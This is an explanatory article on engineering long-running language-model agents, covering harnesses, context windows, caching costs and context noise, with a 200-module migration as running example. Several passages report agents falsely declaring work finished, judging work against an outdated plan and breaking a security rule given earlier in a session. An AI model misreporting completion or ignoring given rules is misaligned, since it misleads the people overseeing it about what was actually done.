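# Long-running language model agents: workflow architecture, context, memory and external control

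## From a single prompt to a workflow that runs for days

A large language model is a program that takes text as input and returns text. Developers use these models to build chatbots and agents. An agent carries out a task by editing files, running programs or searching the web, with the model choosing the actions. Some agents now work on a single task for days or weeks, but the model inside them answers one request at a time, usually in seconds or minutes. Ordinary software has to link these requests into one piece of work. Engineers disagree about how much of the work that software should direct and how much they can leave to the model.

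### A model call keeps nothing

Each request to a model, or model call, is stateless, meaning that the model retains nothing from it after replying. OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* describes each request as "independent and stateless". A chatbot appears to remember because its software resends the whole conversation with every new message.

The worked examples in Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the corresponding guide for the Claude models, show this. A greeting on its own uses 12 input tokens (a token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, roughly three quarters of an English word). The request with the follow-up question uses 30, because it also contains the greeting and the reply to it. Developers may even write the model's earlier reply themselves, since the model has no record to check it against.

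Both companies can also store the conversation on their servers, so that the developer sends only the new message. Anthropic's version is in beta, and a stored thread expires five minutes after its last request. Storing the conversation this way reduces the developer's bookkeeping but gives the model no memory. OpenAI still bills all earlier tokens in the conversation as input on every call.

In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude host the word game, which means thinking of a secret word and answering guesses about its letters. The chatbots answered the guesses, but they didn't keep a secret word from one turn to the next. Even if a model chose a word in its hidden reasoning, the chat interface discarded that reasoning before the next turn.

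The paper proves that a model restricted to the visible conversation cannot avoid this without giving the word away. Suppose the letters so far fit both "cake" and "lane", and the player guesses K. A host who chose "cake" must answer yes, while one who chose "lane" must answer no. The model's reply depends only on the conversation, which is identical in the two cases, so it cannot be right in both. When the researchers copied a conversation into several branches and asked about a different candidate word in each, standard chat models of every size failed to stick to one word. The models were consistent when software kept a private note and put it back into the prompt at each turn.

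### Two hundred modules

Suppose a company wants an agent to move 200 software modules from an old library to a new one over several days. Each module takes about four model calls, and each call adds about 2,000 new tokens of source code, edits and test results. That comes to 800 calls and 1.6 million new tokens, or roughly 1.2 million words.

The simplest approach is a single prompt asking for the whole migration. A model without tools cannot open the company's files, so somebody has to paste them in. The reply must contain every rewritten module, and the pasted code and the reply together must fit into the context window, the largest number of tokens that a model can take into account in one call. Even if they fit, the model would write all 200 modules without seeing a test result or an error message. If it guessed wrong about the new library in module 1, it would probably repeat the mistake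 in many of the other 199.

A single prompt is still enough for many applications. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide for developers, recommends the simplest solution that works, which in these cases means one well-prepared call with some retrieved documents and examples.

In a chat, the software also gives the model the conversation history. An engineer pastes in module 1, receives an edit, runs the tests, pastes in the error and receives a correction. The results should be much better, because the model now receives real test output. But the engineer still has to fetch every file, run every command, remember which modules are finished and decide when to stop, over some 800 exchanges. In *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, Mishra-Sharma (2026) describes most scientists who use AI agents as still working in roughly this way, managing each step themselves.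 He recommends stating the objective and letting the agents work towards it on their own.

### The agent loop

To take the engineer out of each exchange, the software has to give the model tools and call it again without waiting for a person. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how this works in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent that runs on the user's own computer. The software first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a description of each available tool (one of which runs commands on the computer), the agent's permissions, the current folder and finally the user's request. The model then returns either a message for the user or a request to use a tool. If the model requests a tool, the software executes the request, appends the result to the prompt and calls the model again. The cycle ends when the model returns a message without requesting another tool.

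For module 1 of the migration, the loop might take four calls. On the first, the model returns a request to read the module's source file. The second call includes the file's contents, and the model returns an edit. On the third, it returns a request to run the tests. The fourth call includes the test output, which shows that every test passed, and the model returns a short message reporting success. The loop stops because that message contains no tool request. A failed test would have led to another edit and another test run, so four calls per module can only be an average.

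The model is as stateless here as in a chat. Codex sends the full history with every request even though OpenAI's interface could store it. Bolin explains that this keeps every request stateless and suits customers who do not allow OpenAI to retain their data. The history includes the model's earlier private reasoning in encrypted form, so a coding agent of this type keeps that reasoning between calls, unlike the Hangman hosts.

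Engineers call the software around the model a harness. The definition in *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) covers what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the system stores its state, when checks run, how it recovers from failures and when it may stop. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) is stricter and requires four components, all present while the task is running: a loop, an interface to tools, management of the context (the text the model receives in one call), and control mechanisms such as limits and verification. The timing requirement excludes evaluation harnesses, which act only after the task is over.

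These definitions differ on whether a harness should check the model's work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) assigns all reasoning to the model and describes a harness that "does not second-guess model outputs". But a harness that runs the tests itself and stops if they fail does second-guess the model's outputs, and under the four conditions a system with no control mechanisms would not count as a harness. The broader meaning, which includes such checks, fits existing systems better. It leaves open how much checking is worthwhile, which is the main point of disagreement.

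The bare loop runs until the model ends it. Anthropic notes that developers commonly add a limit, such as a maximum number of iterations. This keeps the loop from running forever but does not prevent it from ending too early.

### Work that outlasts one session

The history grows with every call and eventually no longer fits into the context window. Over several days, the computer may also restart or a network connection may fail. The harness then has to start the model again with an empty or shortened context, and anything not saved outside that context is lost.

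Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) compares an agent working across many sessions, each a continuous run that begins with a fresh context, to a software project whose engineers work in shifts and remember nothing of the shift before. Anthropic's engineers had run Claude Opus 4.5 in a loop and asked it to build a copy of the claude.ai website from one high-level prompt. The agent kept failing in two ways. It attempted too much at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature, so the next session had to guess what the half-written code was for. Later in the project, a new session would find that much of the site already worked and declare the job finished. Anthropic gives no figures for how often either failure happened. In the migration, the second failure could occur when a session opens the project after 120 modules, finds the new library nearly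 everywhere and reports success.

Anthropic's solution relied mostly on files. The first session expanded the prompt into a list of more than 200 features, each marked "failing", and started a progress log. Each later session made incremental progress, left the code in order and wrote a note for the next session. The equivalent for the migration is a file with 200 lines, each naming a module and its status. A new session reads the file, takes the first unfinished module, migrates it, tests it and updates the line. If the computer fails during module 73, the next session can find its place from the file. The work stops when every module is marked finished, so the decision to stop does not depend on a general impression of the code.

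You still can't tell from a status file whether a half-finished step on module 73 took effect before the crash. More elaborate systems record every step. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that keeps a log of all events outside the harness, so that if the harness crashes, a new one can read the log and resume from the last event. (Confusingly, the post calls this log the session.) Durable execution applies the same idea to programs more generally, recording each completed step so that a restart skips it.

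With storage, restarts and a stopping rule, a model can make substantial progress on a large project. Anthropic reports that Claude worked on a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into machine code, for roughly 2,000 sessions, until the compiler could compile the Linux kernel. The sessions were linked by a set of tests, a record of progress and a loop that ran until the work met all the success criteria. This is evidence from one project, reported by the company that sells the model, and compilers are unusually easy to test.

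### Workflows and agents

The word "agent" has caused a good deal of confusion. In *Building effective agents*, a blog note on the Anthropic guide of the same name, Willison complained that most people who use the term assume everyone else shares their definition, and he praised the guide for stating one. The guide, by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, distinguishes workflows, in which code written in advance determines the path through the task, from agents, in which the model directs its own process and tool use.

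Workflows and agents can both be drawn as steps joined by arrows. In a workflow, as Baldelli and colleagues put it, the programmer has fixed the arrows and the model only does the work at certain steps, while in an agent the model chooses which arrow to follow.

As a pure workflow, the migration would be a script that goes through the 200 modules in order and calls the model four times for each one, to find the uses of the old library, rewrite them, correct any errors and write a summary. Between calls, the script could apply a gate, a check that the work must pass before the next step starts. As a pure agent, the migration would be a model with access to the files and a single instruction to move everything to the new library.

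Each version has a weakness. The script would fail at the first module that can't move until another has moved, unless its author had planned for that case. The agent could notice the dependency and change the order, but it could also skip a module or stop at 120. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks that need consistency, and agents for tasks where nobody can predict the number of steps. It also warns that an agent's autonomy raises costs and can let errors compound.

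Most long-running systems mix the two, because most long tasks are predictable in some parts and not in others. The company knows its list of modules before the work begins, and going through the list takes no judgement. But nobody knows how to rewrite a particular module until they have read it. So it makes sense for code to hold the list, start the sessions and run the tests, and for an agent to do whatever it finds necessary inside each module. *A Survey on Agent Workflow* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this arrangement agent-as-a-node, in which each step of a fixed workflow is itself an agent. It also describes the reverse, agent-as-a-planner, in which a central agent plans the steps and hands them to other components.

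A later Anthropic post on harness design for long-running applications describes a system that combines rules fixed in code with decisions left to the models. One model expanded a short request into a specification, a second wrote the program feature by feature, and a third tested the result. The harness fixed that order and failed any feature that scored below a set threshold on any criterion. But before each feature, the writing and testing models negotiated what would count as finished. Anthropic deliberately kept the specification vague about technical details, because a mistake in a detailed plan would have carried over into everything built on it. This risk is a reason to leave some decisions to the model even when code could make them.

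### What "long-running" can mean

People call an agent long-running for at least three different reasons, and the label hides quite different engineering problems.

One way a run can be long is in its number of steps. The migration, with its 800 calls, is long in this sense, and so was the compiler. A run with many steps can fill the context window and gives errors many chances to occur, even if it finishes within a day.

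Another is elapsed time. Prakash's *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (2026) follows an agent that orders spare parts for a manufacturer. It collects quotes from suppliers, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and then waits three weeks for the delivery. The agent does very little during those weeks, but it has to persist through them and react sensibly if the supplier raises the price. Cloudflare's *Long-running agents* describes such an agent as existing continuously but running intermittently. Its stored state survives while the process sleeps, but anything held only in working memory is lost. Cloudflare sells hosting for such agents, so it has an interest in promoting this description, but the waits it lists (hours or days for a person's approval, months for a scheduled task) are ordinary in office work.

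The remaining sense concerns how long a task would take a skilled human, not how long the agent runs. The research organisation METR rates models by their time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a 50% success rate. An agent may finish a task of eight human hours in forty minutes. Prakash distinguishes his own use of "long horizon" from benchmark figures of this general kind, which he describes as how long an agent can keep working without interruption. That description is loose, at least for METR's figure, which is based on the human's time rather than the agent's.

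The same 800 calls could require very different time horizons, depending on how independent the modules are. Suppose a programmer would need an hour for each module, so that the whole migration would take 200 hours of human work, or five working weeks. If the modules are largely independent, the agent can manage without a 200-hour time horizon, as long as it is very reliable at one-hour tasks and has a harness that tracks which modules are done. If every module depends on design choices made in earlier ones, the job is closer to a single five-week task and is much harder for the model.

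### Four decisions

In every workflow, someone or something has to decide what the model sees, what the system keeps, what comes next and when the work is done. Either code or the model can make each of these decisions.

| Decision | If code takes it | If the model takes it |
|---|---|---|
| What the model sees | The harness sends one module's source and its latest test results | The model searches the project and opens the files it considers relevant |
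| What the system keeps | The harness updates a status list after every test run | The model writes its own notes for the next session |
| What comes next | A script takes the next module on the list | The model picks a module, or returns to an earlier one |
| When the work is done | All 200 modules pass their tests | The model reports that it has finished |

A person can take any of the four as well, for instance by approving each group of 20 modules before the next begins.

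A designer need not answer all of these questions in the same way. What the system keeps and what the model sees are particularly easy to confuse, since in a simple chat they are the same text. Anthropic separated them in its hosted service, where the log keeps every event and the harness selects which events to show the model. The engineers did this because nobody can tell in advance which details a later step will need, so permanently deleting text is risky in a way that omitting it from one call is not.

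Code can decide when the migration is done, but the rule in the table is only as reliable as the company's tests. If 30 of the 200 modules have tests that never use the old library, those modules will pass before the agent has changed a line.

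## The context window as a limit on capacity and cost

In the migration of 200 modules, a harness can at first avoid selecting what the model sees by sending the whole history with every call. At 2,000 new tokens per call, the history reaches a million tokens at call 500, when the agent has finished 125 modules. Most leading models have a context window of about a million tokens, so the other 75 modules don't fit. The 500 calls also cost far more than processing a million tokens once, because the model processes the earlier history again on each call.

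### Why the window is finite

Language models relate the tokens of a text to one another through attention. For each token, the model computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. It compares the token's query with the keys of the tokens before it, and the better the match, the more of the earlier token's value it mixes in. A prompt of n tokens therefore needs roughly n²/2 comparisons at each layer of the model, which is 2 million for the first call of the migration and 500 billion for the 500th.

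The server keeps the keys and values in memory so that it doesn't have to compute them again for every new token of the reply. Each new token then takes a single pass over the stored keys, but a longer context makes that pass longer and takes up more memory. A graphics processor has a fixed amount of memory, so it can serve fewer long requests at once than short ones. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) compared the cost per generated token of three open-weight models with windows of 256,000 and 16,000 tokens. The larger window cost 3.6 times as much for GLM 5.2, 5.6 times as much for Kimi K2.6 and 7 times as much for Qwen 3 Coder Next.

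Some designs slow this growth. In Gemma 4 31B, some layers attend to only the last 1,024 tokens, while others attend to the whole context. Researchers have also proposed models whose cost per token stays constant at any length, but according to Belcak and colleagues, no popular model fully uses the idea. Besides hardware, a model's training also affects how long a text it can handle, and the company running the model may set a lower limit than the model would allow.

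### From 128,000 tokens to a million

In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o had a context window of 128,000 tokens and Google's Gemini 1.5 had one of a million. Breunig (2026), in *The State of Context Engineering*, recalls the hope at the time that developers could soon put everything into the context and let the model sort it out. Meta's Llama 4 Scout later advertised 10 million tokens, but it was difficult to run and was never widely adopted. Anthropic's Opus models took longer to reach a million. Anthropic lists 200,000 tokens for Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and a million for Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

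By late 2026, leading models usually had a context window of about a million tokens. OpenAI's developer reference page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, and Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* lists 1 million. AI Toolbox (2026), a third-party site, lists 1,048,576 for Google's Gemini 4 models. Among the open models, GLM 5.2 also has a million, while Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3 Coder Next have about a quarter of that. For comparison, Belcak and colleagues estimate that *War and Peace* is 753,000 tokens long.

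The context window also has to hold the model's reply. Astra's window of 1,050,000 tokens allows at most 922,000 for input and up to 128,000 for output. On Astra, the migration would therefore reach the input limit at call 462, during module 116.

### When the history no longer fits

What happens when the input exceeds the context window depends on the provider and the harness. In the simplest case, the call fails. In *Gemini-robotics-er-1.6-preview input token limit doesn't match documentation*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reported an error for exceeding the maximum of 131,072 input tokens, although the documentation listed a limit of 1,048,576. If the harness has no rule for handling this error, the run ends.

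A harness can avoid the error by truncation, dropping the oldest messages until the rest fits. In the migration, the oldest messages contain the original instructions and the first decisions about how to use the new library. A careful developer would exempt the instructions from truncation, but the decisions are harder to identify with a fixed rule.

The harness can also make the model summarise the history and carry on from the summary. It has to do this before the window is full, because the call that writes the summary needs space too. In one configuration that Belcak and colleagues tested, the limit was 48,000 tokens and summarising started at 36,000. A summary always loses something. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the example of details about why a fix failed. OpenAI therefore added an experimental feature to Codex that lets Astra keep notes from one context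 window to the next and search the earlier windows.

### The cost of rereading

If each call adds k tokens to the history, the model reads k tokens on the first call, 2k on the second and Nk on the Nth. The total is k(1 + 2 + … + N), or kN(N + 1)/2. With k = 2,000 and N = 500, the model reads 250.5 million tokens of input from a history of 1 million. Doubling the number of calls roughly quadruples the total input.

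This costs about $1,250 at Anthropic's price of $5 per million input tokens for Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*, the price per token is the same for a request of 900,000 tokens as for one of 9,000. OpenAI, by contrast, doubles Astra's input price for the entire request if it has more than 272,000 input tokens. In the migration, every call from the 137th onwards, starting with module 35, would exceed that threshold.

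Most of this reading repeats work that the server has already done. With prompt caching, the provider keeps the keys and values between requests and charges less for the part of the prompt that it has already processed. Opus 4.6 costs $0.50 per million cached tokens, a tenth of the normal input price. Adding new text to the cache costs slightly more than ordinary input. Anthropic's price list gives $6.25 per million tokens for Opus 4.5, which has the same input and cache-reading prices as Opus 4.6. At these rates, the 500 calls would cost about $125 for cached text and $6 for new text, about $131 in total.

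That is a large saving, but the total still grows with the square of the number of calls. Suppose the harness starts each module with an empty context. The four calls for a module then read 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens, or 20,000 per module and 2.5 million for all 125. This costs $12.50 without any caching. This approach would also need some notes about earlier modules, but these could add many tokens before the cost reached $131. Neither figure includes the model's output or standing instructions.

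Caching also makes it expensive to trim a long context. After the first layer, a token's key and value depend on all the text before it, so a change near the top of the prompt invalidates everything stored after that point. Suppose the history has reached 800,000 tokens at call 400, and the harness deletes a 2,000-token test result from module 2. This saves a tenth of a cent on each later call, but the server has to process almost 790,000 tokens again for about $4.90, instead of reading them from the cache for $0.40. The deletion would take about 4,500 calls to pay for itself, while deleting the first 400,000 tokens at once would take about 11. It therefore makes sense to trim a cached history rarely and in large pieces.

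Long pauses have a similar effect because the cache expires. Anthropic charges $6.25 per million tokens for a cache that lasts five minutes and $10 for one that lasts an hour. If the agent waits overnight for approval at call 400, rebuilding the cache costs about $5.

### Nominal and usable length

A model may accept a million tokens without being able to use all of them well. *Lost in the Middle* (2023), by Liu and colleagues, found that accuracy dropped when the important information was in the middle of the context. Hsieh and colleagues built RULER (2024), a set of 13 artificial tasks such as finding inserted facts and tracking variables. *Beyond Context Length* (2026), by Qin, Barker and colleagues, summarises the RULER results as showing that most models' effective length was rarely more than half the advertised length.

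The best models have since become much better at finding information in long contexts. A common test is OpenAI's MRCR v2. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) explains that several requests of the same format, with their answers, are hidden in a large amount of other text, and the model must reproduce the answer to a particular one, such as the fifth. The scores below, all supplied by the models' developers, come from OpenAI's announcement, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window*, R&D World and All Things How.

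| Model | MRCR v2 score near 1 million tokens | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.5% | The Decoder |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.3% | R&D World |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.2% | All Things How |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.8% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | OpenAI |

The figures aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI's cover inputs from 512,000 to 1 million tokens and the test has changed over time. Newer models are also not necessarily better at using their context windows. Opus 4.7 did far worse than Opus 4.6 on this test, even though it improved on coding benchmarks. Willison (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, suggested based on Astra's high score that OpenAI may have overcome one of the lasting problems of long contexts, though he had not yet tried the model.

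A long task requires more than finding one passage. Qin and colleagues collected 6,550 questions about texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens and measured how widely the evidence for each answer was scattered. Their measure, dispersion, is the share of the irrelevant text that lies between the first and last pieces of evidence. It is 0 if all the evidence is in one block and 1 if the evidence stretches from the beginning of the text to the end. As the texts got longer, all four models tested (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two Qwen models) lost accuracy sharply on questions with scattered evidence but stayed fairly steady on those with evidence in one place. Qin and colleagues found this association in existing questions and do not claim that dispersion causes the errors.

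In the migration, the agent can check the test output for module 90 by looking in one place, but checking whether modules 3, 60 and 118 all handle dates in the same way requires evidence from several places. Keeping track of what has changed seems harder still. On the *LEAPS* (2026) benchmark, models recalled facts about equally well at 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, but their ability to track a changing state declined steadily. An agent has to track this kind of state if it works out from its history which modules are finished, and a status file would make that unnecessary.

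*General Decision Models* (2026) found that two recent models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, still made the least use of evidence in the middle of their context, even when it was only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens long.

### Length on its own

Longer texts usually contain more distractions and more places to search, so we can't tell from these results whether length itself does harm. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to isolate the effect of length. They took short problems in maths, coding and general knowledge, and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays between the information and the question. Separately, they asked the model to recite the information word for word. With the longest insertions, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems exactly, but its accuracy on them was 24.2%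 lower than without the essays.

The researchers then removed the distraction by replacing the essays with blank space, and accuracy still fell. It also fell when they moved the information next to the question, with the blank space in front of both. Finally, they blocked the models from attending to the filler, so that only the distance between information and question remained. At 30,000 tokens, Llama and Mistral, the two open models in the study, still lost at least 7.9 percentage points on every task, probably because they had less practice with such distances in training.

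It is uncertain how far this applies to current models. Llama and Mistral were small, and the larger commercial models of the time mostly lost less. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7 points on the maths problems and none at adding up variables, while Gemini 2.0 improved on the maths by 6 points. Astra's retrieval scores don't resolve this uncertainty, because the experiment showed that a model can retrieve the information and still fail to use it.

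Mittal (2026) argues in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* that agents' performance declines because of the number of steps, not the length of the context. Mittal gave nine models artificial tasks, such as tracking account balances through a series of operations, with either the full history or a shortened one, and success fell faster with the shortened history. The models were mostly small or old, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. More importantly, shortening the history removed some of the model's own earlier work, so the experiment changed both the length and the available information. Du and colleagues changed only the length, so their experiment is the better test of its effect. Mittal's result is a good reason not to shorten a context by cutting off the old part.

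Du and colleagues shortened the prompt by asking the model to copy out the relevant information, then solve the problem from that copy in a new, short prompt. With about 26,000 tokens of filler in the original prompt, this raised Mistral's score on the maths problems from 35.5% to 66.7%.

### Whether larger windows remove the problem

Model providers have claimed that large windows make much of this effort unnecessary. Google Cloud's *Long context* advises developers to start by putting all the tokens into the window. Anthropic's *Kontextfenster mit 1 Mio. Tokens*, the German announcement of the million-token window for Opus 4.6, says that long work no longer requires developers to use lossy summaries or clear context.

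This is partly right for tasks that fit in the window. With a 128,000-token window, the agent running the migration would have had to summarise its context or start again after 16 modules. With a million tokens, it can reach module 125, and a good model can probably still find an error message from module 10. A 100-module job would fit entirely.

However, the full migration produces 1.6 million tokens. A 2-million-token window would hold them, but the model would read about 641 million tokens over the 800 calls, compared with 4 million if it started afresh for each module. A larger window allows a longer history, which makes each call more expensive.

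There is also evidence that giving the model everything can lower its accuracy. Belcak and colleagues tested models on questions about long documents, either putting the full text in the prompt or storing it in files, where the model used ordinary commands to read the parts it selected. Across seven benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.0 to 30.9 percentage points higher with the files. Opus 4.5 ranged from 0.4 points lower to 40 points higher, but some of the texts were longer than its 200,000-token window, which probably explains part of the gain.

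Both models also worked through multi-step tasks with limits of 8,000 to 48,000 tokens, summarising whenever the context approached the limit. Compared with keeping the full history, accuracy changed by between −3.7 and +5.6 points. This is weaker evidence for work that lasts days, because most of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, would have fitted into a small window anyway. The typical run on that set stayed within 18,000 tokens with GPT-5.6 Sol and 32,000 with Opus 4.5, even with nothing removed.

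OpenAI's product decisions suggest that a million tokens is not enough for long coding sessions. It introduced the searchable notes in Codex together with Astra, the model with the best retrieval score in the table. Some failures also have causes other than running out of space. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, describes a coding agent that reads long guides and test logs, then breaks a security rule it was given at the start of the session. The rule is still in the context but surrounded by other text, and a larger window would not change that.

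## How noise builds up in the context

In the Thoughtworks example, the guides and test logs around the security rule are noise, meaning text in the context that lowers the quality of the model's next step.

Noise and length are separate problems. Du and colleagues found that accuracy could fall even when the added text was blank space, which contains nothing misleading. A short context is still noisy if one of its few sentences is false. Long contexts tend to be noisy too, and many experiments measure the effects of noise and length together.

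Whether a passage is noise also depends on the agent's next step. The agent needs the test output for module 12 while repairing that module, but not while repairing module 50, unless module 50 fails in the same way. This makes it hard to write a fixed rule that removes noise and keeps useful history.

### What the loop leaves behind

The agent loop produces noise even when everything works as intended, because nothing in the basic loop removes old material from the history.

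Suppose the agent's first edit to a module fails the tests and its second edit passes. The history then contains the original code, the failed edit, the error message, the second edit and the final test output. Three versions of the code can be reconstructed from this text, but only one matches the file on disk, and only their order indicates which one is current.

At 8,000 tokens per module, the history reaches 400,000 tokens when the agent finishes module 50, and 98% of those tokens come from earlier modules. Some of this text still matters, such as a decision in module 3 about how to convert dates. Most of it is code and test output that the agent won't need again.

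Plans go out of date too. The consultancy Thoughtworks gives the example of a task that runs for days, during which somebody tells the agent in the chat to drop the invoice export and deliver only a change to login tokens. If the harness later summarises the history, the summary may be more likely to keep the original plan than the correction. The agent then judges its work against the outdated plan and reports that it has finished. The example illustrates the problem but doesn't show how often it happens.

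### Four kinds of noise

The most common terms for these failures are context poisoning, distraction, confusion and clash, which come from Breunig's *Managing Your Context is the Key to Successful Agents* (2025).

Poisoning occurs when an error enters the context and the model keeps treating it as true. Breunig's favourite example comes from an agent that the independent developer Joel Zhang built to play Pokémon with Google's Gemini models. The player has to bribe a thirsty guard with a drink, which Breunig says is lemonade in the original Pokémon Red but tea in the 2004 remake. He quotes Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5, which says the model wrongly concluded several times that it needed the tea and spent "many, many hours" looking for it or trying to hand it over.

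The report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), says the agent was playing Pokémon Blue, the companion version of the original Red, so the tea belonged to a different game. The model had presumably learned about it in training. The report's description of the harness suggests why such a mistake could last. Every 100 turns, the harness cleared the list of recent actions and replaced it with a summary. The summaries stayed in the context, and every 1,000 turns the harness compressed them again. The agent also kept a list of goals, so a false goal could remain after the actions that led to it had been cleared. Google describes errors in the goals and summaries as especially slow to undo.

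The harness included a critic, a second instance of Gemini that reviewed the play every 25 turns to point out hallucinations. But the critic read the same context as the first instance and had the same training, so it was unlikely to detect that the tea did not exist.

In Breunig's scheme, distraction occurs when the history grows so long that it outweighs what the model learned in training. The main example is again the Pokémon agent, which tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans when its context grew far beyond 100,000 tokens. Google itself calls this observation anecdotal, and Breunig's explanation is doubtful. In *Harnessing the Unseen*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues found that a model's trained knowledge had more influence as the context got longer. In the tea example, too, trained knowledge overrode what was on the screen.

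Confusion arises when irrelevant material affects the answer. Breunig's 2025 post cites a test in which a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, failed a query when its prompt described 46 tools, even though the descriptions fit in its context window. It succeeded when the prompt described only 19. Breunig concedes that larger models are better at ignoring surplus material, but he still encounters the problem. He now switches off the memory feature in chatbots because it mixes notes about his work with notes about a project he is doing with his son.

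Clash is a contradiction between two parts of the context. In another Thoughtworks example, the project's documentation still lists an old address for a web service, while the code already uses the new one. The agent follows the documentation and changes the working code back to the old address.

These categories overlap. If an agent wrongly writes in its notes that module 40 passed its tests, the note poisons the context, and the next real test result clashes with the note. The categories help describe failures, but measuring how much damage each kind does requires experiments that change the content of a context while keeping its length roughly constant.

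### Similar sentences and context rot

People use "context rot" to describe both problems caused by noise and problems caused by length. Thoughtworks uses it when the content of a session becomes less relevant, even if the context window still has plenty of space. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) uses it for models becoming less reliable as the input gets longer. Chroma has a commercial interest in this finding because it develops retrieval software, which is more valuable if long prompts work badly, but it has published the code for its experiments.

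Chroma tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the basic test, a long text contained one sentence that answered a question. One question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, and the answer was to write every week. The researchers varied the length of the text and put the sentence in eleven positions. They then added distractors, which are sentences on the same subject that do not answer the question. One distractor gave a college professor's advice to write every day.

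Adding a single distractor sentence lowered accuracy, and adding four lowered it further. One sentence hardly lengthens a long text, so the drop must come mainly from its content. The distractors also lowered accuracy more in longer texts, so length and noise can worsen each other's effects.

When the models failed, Claude models often replied that they could not find an answer, while GPT models were more likely to give a confident wrong one. A wrong answer is more dangerous for an agent because it becomes part of the history for the next call. The migration would be full of distractors, since 200 modules that use the same old library contain similar code and produce similar error messages.

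All 18 models Chroma tested became better at finding the answer when the researchers shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text so that it no longer made sense. This result is hard to explain. Chroma had expected the opposite, since an inserted sentence should stand out more in a coherent essay.

Chroma also tested models on 306 questions about long chat histories. The models received either the full history, about 113,000 tokens on average, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did much better with the short version. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the full history didn't give the dates of a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomatoes, although both dates were there. Reasoning before answering helped, but the models still did better with the short version. This test resembles real use more closely, but the full history is both longer and noisier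 than the excerpt, so we can't tell how much length and noise each contributed. *Not All Needles Are Found* (Ebrahimzadeh and Salili, 2026) also reports that the effect of length depends strongly on how the facts are distributed through the text.

### Answers given too early

The researchers supplied the distractors in Chroma's tests, but an agent also produces its own noise, much of it early attempts that turned out to be wrong.

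Laban and Hayashi (2025) studied this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, using 600 instructions for six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and solving simple maths problems. They divided each instruction into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. In one maths problem, the user first asks when Jay will be ready for a snowball fight, then reveals that he makes 20 snowballs an hour and needs 60. Only in the last message does the user add that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before that message will say three hours and then have to change its answer to five.

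Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was on average 39% lower when the instruction was split across messages than when the model received it all at once. The paper also describes a fall from 90% to 65%, which is a smaller relative drop, so the exact size depends on the averaging. Splitting the instruction into just two messages was enough to cause the problem. The models kept about 95% of their original performance when all the pieces arrived together in one message, so rewording was not the cause. In a 2025 post, Breunig misreads one of these results as a fall in the score of OpenAI's o3 from 98.1 to 64.1. o3 actually kept 98.1% of its performance on the original instructions when the pieces arrived together and 64.1% when they arrived one by one.

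Scores in the best runs, measured by the 90th percentile for each instruction, fell by only 16% on average, but the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled, to about 50 points. The same model could solve a problem in one conversation and fail it in the next. The researchers found that models tended to propose complete solutions too early, fill in missing details with assumptions and then rely on those solutions in later turns.

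A further test with two models nearly isolates the harm from the earlier conversation. The scores are averages over four of the tasks.

| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, with all pieces repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
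| One piece per turn, with earlier pieces repeated every time | 61.8 | 65.3 |

The last message in the fourth row repeats everything in the second row's single message, but GPT-4o scores 14 points lower and GPT-4o mini 18 points lower than in the second row. In the fourth row, the context also holds the earlier conversation, including the model's own premature answers. Length probably explains little of the drop, because the only task with very long inputs was not among the four tasks.

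This applies only partly to agents, because an agent can read a file before it edits anything, while the simulated user in these conversations held the details back. But an agent also learns about a project gradually. If it decides how to replace the old library after reading module 1 and discovers at module 30 that the decision was wrong, the context already contains 29 modules based on that decision.

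### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) directly tested whether models make more errors after seeing their own earlier errors. Each model had a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. The task requires no planning, and nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But Qwen3 32B, the best model in the first experiment, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs.

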